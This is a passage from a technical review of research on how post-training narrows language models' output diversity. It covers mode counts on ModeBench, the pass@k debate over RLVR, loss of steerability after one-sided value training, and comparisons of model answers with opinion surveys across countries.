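The ModeBench team also collected eight answers per problem from seven frontier models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The effective number of modes, calculated as 1/Σq², ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The seven models answered 99 per cent of questions correctly at the three easiest levels, with an average pairwise diversity of 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.57 but answered only 27 per cent correctly.

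Drawing more answers yielded few additional modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol to each of 480 problems. On Python problems with hundreds of possible modes, they found an average of 3.8 modes at the easiest level and 1.3 at the third. On MathIR the average stayed below two, although each problem has at least five modes. Going from 256 to 512 answers added less than 0.3 modes on graph colouring and almost none on the harder Python and MathIR problems. The gain reached 0.6 or 0.7 only on PantryPlan.

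This audit can't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because the team had no earlier checkpoints of these models to compare. Some of the concentration came from the prompts. The MathIR prompt included guidance about how to proceed, and when the team removed that guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost one more mode per eight correct answers.

Different models also favour different answers. For all 21 pairs of models, four answers from each model contained more modes than eight answers from one of the two did on average. So a model doesn't favour an answer simply because any solver would find it easiest.

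### The dispute over pass@k

Most of the earlier argument about RLVR and variety used pass@k. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, using six algorithms and models of at least 7 billion parameters. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026), the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can do.

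One reply was that the training had been too short. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) says that Liu and colleagues blamed limited reinforcement learning and overspecialised pretraining. Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training let models solve more problems, mostly on tasks where the base model had done badly.

Wen and colleagues objected to scoring by pass@k because it credits correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 independent random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. They counted a sample only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct too. On this measure, the trained models stayed ahead at large k.

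Work from 2026 supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that RLVR makes most of its updates on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight samples is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's answers and so harm performance on other problems.

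The argument is a little too strong, because one success in eight tries can be luck. A model with a success rate of 1 per cent has an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Its pass@256 is 92 per cent, so it still has some room to improve.

Chen and colleagues' training runs fit the argument. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable early in training, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

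Whether training raises or lowers pass@k also depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024. On BoxNet, a puzzle task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 per cent. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a trained Qwen3-4B scored 8 to 10 points higher than its base model with up to 64 samples, but the two scored the same with 256.

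Zhou and Li (2026) show in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* that the choice of baseline also matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with PPO and used an exact solver to list every solution to 150 test problems.

| Checkpoint | Correct on one try | Solved within 256 tries | Share of all solutions found in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
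| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The final checkpoint solves more problems than the base model and finds slightly more solutions, but it solves a third fewer problems than the step 50 checkpoint and finds two thirds fewer solutions. The base model scores poorly largely because under 3 per cent of its outputs have the right format, so early training reveals variety that formatting errors had hidden. A study that tests only the first and last checkpoints would miss the later loss.

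### Solving more problems in fewer ways

The number of strategies may not recover even where pass@k does. For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the total probability of all correct answers. Rath and colleagues stress that the formula ignores how that probability is divided among them. Suppose a model starts with ten correct strategies at 2 per cent each and ends with one at 60 per cent. Its pass@k rises, because p has gone from 20 to 60 per cent, although nine of the strategies are lost.

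| | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct modes in 8 samples | In 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 83% | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| After training | 60% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ModeBench found a similar pattern with MaxRL, which protects pass@k by giving extra weight to rare successes. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 87.5 to 76.7 per cent, while MaxRL kept it at 85 per cent. In a single MaxRL run on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@8 rose from 47 to 63 per cent, but pairwise diversity ended at 0.001, meaning that two correct answers to the same problem almost never used different calculations.

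Rath and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning a model on its own shortest correct answers. After training on school mathematics, both models had a pass@32 of about 97 per cent, but the GRPO model's correct solutions were 15 per cent less varied in their three-word sequences. This measure may reflect wording more than method. Like ModeBench's Re:Max, *EliteReplay* (2026) proposes keeping an archive of solutions. It instead measures variety by counting the distinct correct strategies in k samples. This count equals pass@k when all the correct answers to a question use one strategy.

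A model can also start solving new problems without learning a new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by the length of solutions. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 40 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 10,000 tries, so 256 samples will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model succeeds on 35 per cent of tries. The problem then counts as newly solvable, although the model may know only one way to solve it.

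Cheng and colleagues counted strategies directly by taking 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and having a language model group them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before reinforcement learning to 2.66 after. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies and the trained model used only binary search.

About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The method may not be new, because a method that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

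### Solutions the model no longer starts

Zhou and Li also tested whether the model had lost the missing Countdown solutions or had only become unlikely to produce them. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, then started the model's answer with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let it continue. At the final checkpoint, this raised the rate of correct solutions in the chosen group from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. At step 50, the same openings had given 11.3 per cent. So the model had become better at finishing these solutions, even though it had stopped starting them on its own.

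This suggests default collapse more than a loss of ability. But prompts that asked for a different method didn't restore the range of solutions, so a user who can only give instructions might not be able to recover it.

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang and colleagues prompted models for different solution methods during RLVR and found that these methods became harder to elicit as training continued. Accuracy later dropped abruptly in two model families and under five training recipes. They argue that the loss of strategies caused the drop, because a model needs some minimum number of strategies to handle varied problems. An index of how similarly the sampled answers push the model's outputs rose before accuracy fell, which fits their account but doesn't rule out another cause of both changes.

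### From solved questions to unsolved ones

GRPO learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong. If training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, its answers to questions it had never solved would stay as varied as the base model's.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They counted the questions solved and the different final answers sampled over a whole training run, then compared these counts with those from the same number of samples from the unchanged base model. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but eventually it had solved fewer than the base model. It had also tried fewer different answers than the base model on questions not yet solved.

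The comparison of answer counts is imperfect because the two sets of unsolved questions aren't identical. Losing some wrong answers could be useful if the remaining guesses were better, but the model solved fewer questions by the end of training, so it had lost some useful guesses too.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the spread by how updates overlap. To first order, an update on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ by

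$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\,K,\qquad K=\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. The product K is large when the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways and negative when they pull in opposite directions. A negative K means that reinforcing a solution to one problem makes the solution to the other less likely.

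Computing K for a whole language model was impractical, so they tracked its effect on correct solutions the base model had written. Those solutions became less likely as training continued, and pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Pairs of checkpoints with larger drops in these probabilities tended to have larger drops in pass@128. Part of the fall in probability may reflect a change in writing style, since they measured the probability of particular texts rather than of the methods used in them.

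Training on one subject can affect others in the same way. Cheng and colleagues model an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their model, training that doubles a strategy's probability on one problem also makes that strategy more likely on similar problems, including those where it doesn't work. Their experiments fit this only loosely, since the same mathematics data moved Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

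### Language models as the source of mutations

Some evolutionary systems now use a language model for the mutation step, giving it a program and asking for a changed version. If the model kept producing the same few forms, selection would have few distinct variants to choose from.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) isolated this step in *Mutation Without Variation*. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so selection played no part. The programs controlled an agent on a grid. When counting structures, they ignored details such as whether the agent turned left or right.

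The experiment used 150 chains, with 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 structures.

The number of structures depended heavily on the wording. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 structures over 30 repeats, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced 140, close to the classical operator's count. Low counts are partly due to the model following the instruction, since a small change need not alter the structure. But most of the 50 wordings gave low counts, and similar wordings could give very different counts.

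The number of structures also varied across the seven models or settings, from one for Claude Sonnet 4 to 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on. Gurkan and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether post-training causes the repetition.

### Why mode counts and embeddings disagree

The large losses on ModeBench seem to conflict with the Olmo 3 results of Karouzos and colleagues, in which RL-Zero checkpoints kept 93 per cent of the base model's embedding diversity. Part of the difference comes from how diversity is measured. The calculations 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 are separate modes, but they differ by only a few characters, so their embeddings may be close. Embedding averages also usually include wrong answers, which can hide narrowing among the correct ones. This may have happened with the RL-Zero model trained longest on code.

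The training also differed. ModeBench's models went through a few hundred very similar problems eight times and learned to give short answers without written-out reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' models went through 48,000 varied problems only about twice, and the number of strategies fell by 18 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and definitions, but it suggests that repeated training on a narrow set of problems reduces variety more.

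Zhou and Li found further evidence that the measure isn't the whole explanation. They looked at which calculation a model does first, which depends more on its approach than on its wording. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, RLVR made this choice less varied on mathematics problems. In Olmo 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, the choice stayed varied while accuracy rose. However, the measurements for Olmo 3 start at the SFT checkpoint, so they don't capture any variety lost during SFT.

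SFT can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) notes that SFT datasets often contain only one or a few worked solutions per problem, and that pass@k often falls as pass@1 rises. In Zhou and Li's comparison on Countdown, however, an SFT model found more than twice as many solutions as the RLVR model. The number of worked solutions per problem may therefore matter as much as the training method.

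Researchers could separate the effects of measurement and training by running ModeBench on the RL-Zero checkpoints and measuring embedding distances in ModeBench's own training runs. If the RL-Zero checkpoints had kept their modes, ModeBench's large losses would more likely be due to the narrow training. If they had lost modes, that would show that embedding distance failed to measure the narrowing.

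## Training experiments on contested values

In training experiments on contested values, researchers choose which stance to favour in training and then measure how this affects the others. This lets them test steerability under controlled conditions by training a model toward one view and then asking it to express another.

### Training toward one side of a dilemma

Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions from CDEval, a benchmark built on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference. These include acceptance of hierarchy, comfort with uncertainty, and individual freedom versus duty to a group. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. In one, you disagree with your team leader and can either defend your view or defer to their judgement.

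The researchers trained a separate copy of the model toward each pole of each dimension, for twelve runs per setting. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. All the training questions were multiple-choice. For testing, they held back every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other topics.

Suppose training has favoured deferring to leaders. If the model chooses the deferential option on nearly every question when the prompt gives no guidance, its default has collapsed. The steering test adds a principle to the prompt, such as preferring equal standing and questioning authority, and tells the model to follow it without exception. If the model still defers, steering has failed. Each question is asked once with a principle favouring deference and once with a principle favouring equality, and it counts as steerable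 only if the model follows the principle both times. A model that guessed at random would pass on 25 per cent of questions, and one that always chose the same side would pass on none.

The table shows the results of SFT on Llama-3.1, averaged over twelve runs of about 1,400 updates each. Another language model rated the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced.

| Test on held-out questions | Before training | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
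|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: follows both principles | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Free text, no principle (7 = trained pole) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Free text, told to take the opposite pole (7 = opposite pole) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

By the end of training, the models chose the trained pole on almost every multiple-choice question that included no principle. Steerability was just as low on questions about work and family, at 1 per cent, so the models had learned a general leaning, not just answers on particular topics.

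Free-text steerability declined later and less than multiple-choice steerability. After 1,314 updates, the models chose the trained side under both principles on almost every multiple-choice question, but they still leaned toward the opposite side when told to argue for it in their own words. In GPT-4.1 mini, free-text steerability stayed high until the last two checkpoints. Most people use assistants through free text, so the multiple-choice figures probably overstate the loss users would notice. But an average of 5.1 could mean every answer is lukewarm, or seven in ten follow the request as well as before and the other three argue for the trained side.

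### The KL penalty and the length of training

In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues varied the KL coefficient from 0.2 to 0.001. At 0.2, the models chose the trained pole by default on 52 per cent of questions, about as often as before training. The share rose to 69 per cent at 0.05 and to between 86 and 96 per cent at 0.02 and below. Multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every coefficient, and it fell faster at lower coefficients.

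In the DPO runs, the default collapsed almost completely at every coefficient, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a coefficient of 2 and fell below 25 per cent with 0.05. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still be steerable.

Free-text steerability after RLHF didn't follow this pattern. It fell with longer training, but models with the weakest penalty, a coefficient of 0.001, ended at 5.4, compared with 4.3 for those with a coefficient of 0.1. This may be because Dierking and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the two options to sum to 1 and applied the penalty only to those, so it didn't restrain changes in anything else the model might write. With a coefficient of 0.1, the average probability of the two answer letters together fell from more than 90 per cent before training to 13 per cent in the final models. An ordinary KL penalty on whole answers might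 protect free-text steerability better.

The one-sided target that all three methods shared is a more likely cause of default collapse and steerability loss than reinforcement learning or drift from finite samples. SFT produced both effects without using a reward, so neither is specific to reinforcement learning. Drift from finite samples can't explain the RLHF results, because the team calculated the expected reward over the two options exactly instead of sampling answers.

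### Whether the model can still tell the views apart

Steering can fail because the model cannot identify which option matches the principle, or because it can but chooses the other option. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues showed the model the same questions and principles but asked only which option matched the principle. The prompt said the question was not about the model's own preference. They counted a question as recognised if the model matched both principles correctly.

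Recognition fell from 76 to 11 per cent during SFT of Llama-3.1. On most of the questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller number, the model identified the right option but didn't choose it when told to.

This suggests that the model mostly can't tell, but the test leaves room for doubt. Before training, steerability was 12 points higher than recognition, so on at least 12 per cent of questions the model followed both principles without passing the recognition test. A model could also fail both tests because it picks the trained option whenever the two appear together, whatever the prompt asks. The free-text answers fit this explanation, since the model argued for equal standing on request, which it could hardly have done if it could no longer work out what equal standing implied.

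### Restoring steerability

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final SFT versions of Llama-3.1 only on recognition questions, covering both poles. Steerability on held-out questions rose from near zero to over 90 per cent within a few updates and ended at 95 per cent. The models still chose the originally trained pole by default on 90 per cent of questions. In the example, a retrained model would still advise deferring to the team leader if the prompt gave no guidance, but would advise defending one's view if told to value equal standing.

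Some runs went less well. The model trained toward short-term goals kept its default on only 35 per cent of questions, and in another run only 21 per cent of free-text answers were usable. Seven of the twelve repaired models also put less than 20 per cent of their probability on the two answer letters, which makes their multiple-choice scores less reliable. The five models that put at least half on the letters averaged 95 per cent steerability, so low letter probabilities don't account for the recovery.

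The repair suggests that one-sided training had made the other perspective hard to elicit without erasing it. Each run used only about 220 to 250 different training questions, very few for teaching a perspective from scratch, and the improvement carried over to work and family questions. Similarly, Zhou and Li's Countdown models could finish solutions that they no longer started on their own.

However, the recognition questions supplied correct answers for both poles, in wording close to the steering prompts. The models may therefore have learned a new skill as well as recovered an old one. A second experiment, on political questions from Pew surveys, supports this. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both principles on 46 per cent of these questions. One-sided SFT lowered this to 31 per cent, and recognition training raised it to 66 per cent, above the starting point.

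Whichever explanation is right, the repair required more training. A developer can do that, but someone who can only write prompts can't.

### Less one-sided data

Dierking and colleagues made their training signals one-sided so that they could attribute any loss of variety to training. They don't claim that the results describe deployed models. Their models are small compared with current frontier systems, and they ran each setting only once for each pole. Questions with two poles leave out compromises, such as raising a disagreement with a team leader in private.

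Ordinary preference data may contain a much weaker signal about values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through SFT and then preference training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

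SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points instead.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training does little to change these stances, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset express nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers differed in values, preference training did reshape the models' stances. Their conclusion about standard data is a little too strong, because training on it with PPO raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, a relative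 of DPO that doesn't use a reference model, raised it by 27.

One-sided training data can have wide effects even when it doesn't look extreme. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers written in dry academic prose with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment, but barely changed on neutral questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt produced a smaller shift in the same direction. Graham and colleagues measured the model's unprompted leanings but not its steerability, so their results support only the finding that one-sided defaults spread beyond the training topic.

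### Raters who disagree

A training signal can become one-sided even when raters have different preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early experiment with GPT-2. In its film-review data, 80 per cent of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. After RLHF with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were no more concise than before. The two preferences were compatible, since the paper's MaxMin objective produced reviews that were both positive and short.

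They also fitted single reward models to pairs of groups with different preferences and measured how often each model agreed with each of its two groups on new comparisons.

| Majority to minority | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

With a 2:1 majority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance, and with larger majorities it did worse than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues then used such reward models to train Tulu2-7B with PPO. With a 10:1 majority, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 54 to 56 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards, but in only 45 or 46 per cent by the minority's. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so chance could explain any one of them, but the result was similar for all three pairs of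 groups. GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the answers.

Dierking and colleagues found the same amplification on the cultural dilemmas. In some RLHF runs, they reversed the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions. With a 75–25 split, the reward models scored the majority pole higher on nearly every question, including held-out questions. With the weakest KL penalty, the trained models chose that pole by default 93 per cent of the time, about the same as with unanimous raters.

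With a 55–45 split, the language models chose the majority's pole 70 per cent of the time. The Gibbs formula gives near-total concentration for a majority of that size. The lower figure was due to the reward models, not to any protection the objective gave the minority. The reward models had learned only tiny differences between the poles, with a median of 0.01 or less, and often favoured the minority's pole. The penalty was so weak that even these small differences make the optimal model's answer to a question almost certain. Individual answers could therefore still be one-sided, with some questions going to the majority's side and others to the minority's.

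In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, and raters gave different scores to the same response in about 85 per cent of cases. Models trained with DPO on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than models trained on the majority's verdict. Part of that advantage may come from having more data, since each response had about three ratings. The experiment shows that majority voting discards useful information, but it doesn't show whether majority voting narrows a model's range of views, because it measured only toxicity and emotional awareness.

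### Separate models for separate countries

If one reward favours the majority, a developer could train a separate model for each group. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried this with countries in *PLURAL*. They used language models to turn answers from the Integrated Values Survey into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, representing 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. They then used DPO to train separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

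The researchers tested the models on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers. Training brought each model's average scores closer to its country's, reducing the error by between 16 per cent for Japan and 28 per cent for India. In blind comparisons, participants from India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's reply as more typical of their country about 66 per cent of the time.

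The five models nevertheless remained much more alike than the five countries. On GLOBE's seven-point scale, the average distance between two profiles was 0.494 for the countries and 0.089 for the models, or 18 per cent as much. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced DPO with SFT on the preferred replies, this percentage rose to 23 after one pass through the data and 30 after two.

They interpret this as post-training compressing the differences between countries. But all five models started as the same model, so training created the differences the team measured, and the low figures show that it didn't create enough of them. DPO's penalty for moving away from the shared starting model may have kept the five similar, and the increase after a second pass of SFT suggests that longer training would separate them further.

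The GLOBE comparison also uses only average scores. A model could match India's average on every dimension and still give the same advice each time on a question that divides Indians.

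## Comparing model answers with opinion surveys

Opinion polls record how a population's answers to a question are distributed, so researchers can compare them with a model's whole distribution of answers. They give the model a multiple-choice question from a poll and record the probability it assigns to each option's letter. They then rescale these probabilities to sum to 1 and measure how far the resulting distribution is from the distribution of people's answers.

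Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They numbered each question's N options in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", and defined agreement as

$$A=1-\frac{W(D_{\text{model}},D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}$$

averaged over the questions. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. Suppose there are four options and everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always picks the second option scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

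Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. With two options, agreement is one minus the difference between the model's and the survey respondents' shares for either option. The table counts every reply other than "a strong economy" as a choice of democracy, and adds a hypothetical model that chooses each option half the time.

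| Country | People choosing the economy | Agreement with the model | Agreement with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Durmus and colleagues instead used one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which gives the model scores of 0.55, 0.49 and 0.22. On either measure, the model is closest to Americans. But the coin scores higher than the model in all three countries, even though a coin flip contains no information about any of them. Agreement depends on which side a model favours and on how concentrated its answers are, and a low score alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

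### The first comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The table shows how closely three of the OpenAI models agreed with four groups of Americans.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-002 (no RLHF) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
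| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The later models agree less with every group, and the drop is larger for conservatives and people on low incomes. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99 per cent, usually the most common answer among liberals and moderates. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, a rate that few groups of real Democrats would match. However, as in the forum dispute over mode collapse, davinci was not the base model of the other two, so the differences between them can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

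All nine models poorly matched the opinions of certain groups, including people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Because this was also true of the base models, post-training can't be the only cause.

Durmus and colleagues asked one Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The model had been trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles to guide feedback. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The team did not include a base model in the comparison, but they varied the amount of RLHF and report in a footnote that this had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched.

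Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on the same international questions. The table gives Jensen–Shannon distances, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | United States, before → after | Japan, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 |
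| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

Each model moved away from both countries by similar amounts. The two countries are only 0.26 apart, and most of the trained models were about twice that far from either one. This pattern fits a loss of spread better than a shift from one nation's views to another's. The paper describes Alpaca and Tulu as RLHF models, but both were produced by SFT, so their increases don't show an effect of reinforcement learning. Sorensen and colleagues also advise caution about the GPT-3 pair, because they couldn't confirm that the first model was the base of the second.

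They suggest that pretraining favours matching a population because a model predicts text best if it expresses each opinion as often as writers do. RLHF does not favour this. But the population is people who write on the internet, which may be why even the base models' answers differed somewhat from those of both countries.

### Guessing, describing and answering

A base model can also seem to match a divided public because it doesn't understand the question and spreads its probability evenly. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by scoring models against a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. A score of 100 is a perfect match with people's answers, and 0 is no better than the uniform guess.

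Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored only 15.9, and Gemma 3 4B scored −0.65. The base models' advantage in the earlier studies may therefore be due in large part to flat answers. The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was post-trained and scored 40.8. Post-training improved scores on questions where most people agree and lowered them on questions that divide people. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the opposing effects of better instruction-following and lower entropy.

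The comparison between base and post-trained models isn't quite like for like, because Hu and colleagues took option probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%". They did this because it made the post-trained models' predictions much more accurate. Those models' scores therefore reflect what they can report about a population, which may differ from how they would answer the questions themselves.

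Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured this difference with GPT-4o. They had the model answer 100 Pew questions as 100 personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They compared the pooled answers with the real poll by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. The distance was 0.46, but it fell to 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public had answered.

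This was partly because each persona's answers hardly varied. In a test that repeated each question 50 times, 57 per cent of the combinations of persona and question produced the same answer every time. One real person might be that consistent, but a persona represents everyone who shares its six traits, and those people disagree with one another.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether models could vary their answers when no opinion was involved, by telling them to answer at stated rates, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. For OLMo 2, the average distance from the requested rates was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO together account for about 85 per cent of the increase. Mistral 7B's distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although its post-training is publicly described as SFT without RLHF. These results agree with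 the embedding comparisons of Olmo checkpoints, where most of the narrowing came before reinforcement learning. The results don't show which opinions disappeared, because the options had no political or moral content.

### Wording, order and forced choice

Jang and colleagues reduced the error of the persona method by 21 per cent by shuffling the order of the options and rephrasing the question between calls. GPT-4o's answer to any one version of a question barely varied, and the extra variety came from the changes in the prompt. So a model's answers can come closer to those of a divided public because they depend on which option comes first. Jang and colleagues also cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that reordering the options pushes models' answers towards an even split.

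*Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that how closely a model's answers matched those of individual respondents depended strongly on the method used to get the answers. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and option orders, and their conclusions held. Comparing models within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing scores from two studies that used different methods.

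Multiple choice also prevents models from setting out several views, as many assistants do in conversation. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, their model chose "depends on the situation" and added that it had no personal beliefs. On a survey score, this counts as disagreement with everyone who gave a definite answer. Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat version had come to present both sides of contested questions most of the time, and forced choice would miss this change.

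*POW* (2025) also uses a questionnaire, but looks for a range of positions. It tests 28 models to find the most extreme political positions each will express, because a model that gives moderate answers by default may still argue for much more radical views, or may refuse to.

### Comparing people with free-text answers

Newer studies let models answer in their own words. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as one from a person struggling with a loss. For each request, participants chose between responses that reflected different values. One response to the grieving person might appeal to faith, and another might emphasize that healing takes time.

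The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely over both. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, their average scores fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive quarter. Only 41 per cent of people's scores were in the region the models covered. The models leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

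Raising the temperature didn't reliably help. Only 15 per cent of sets of four answers to the same request included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included at least one that expressed survival values. When the prompt asked for four responses with diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent, so the models could write many of the missing answers but rarely did so by default. The study compares models with people and not with their own base versions, so it can't show whether post-training caused the lean. GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and it was right on 80 to 91 per cent of responses with known labels.

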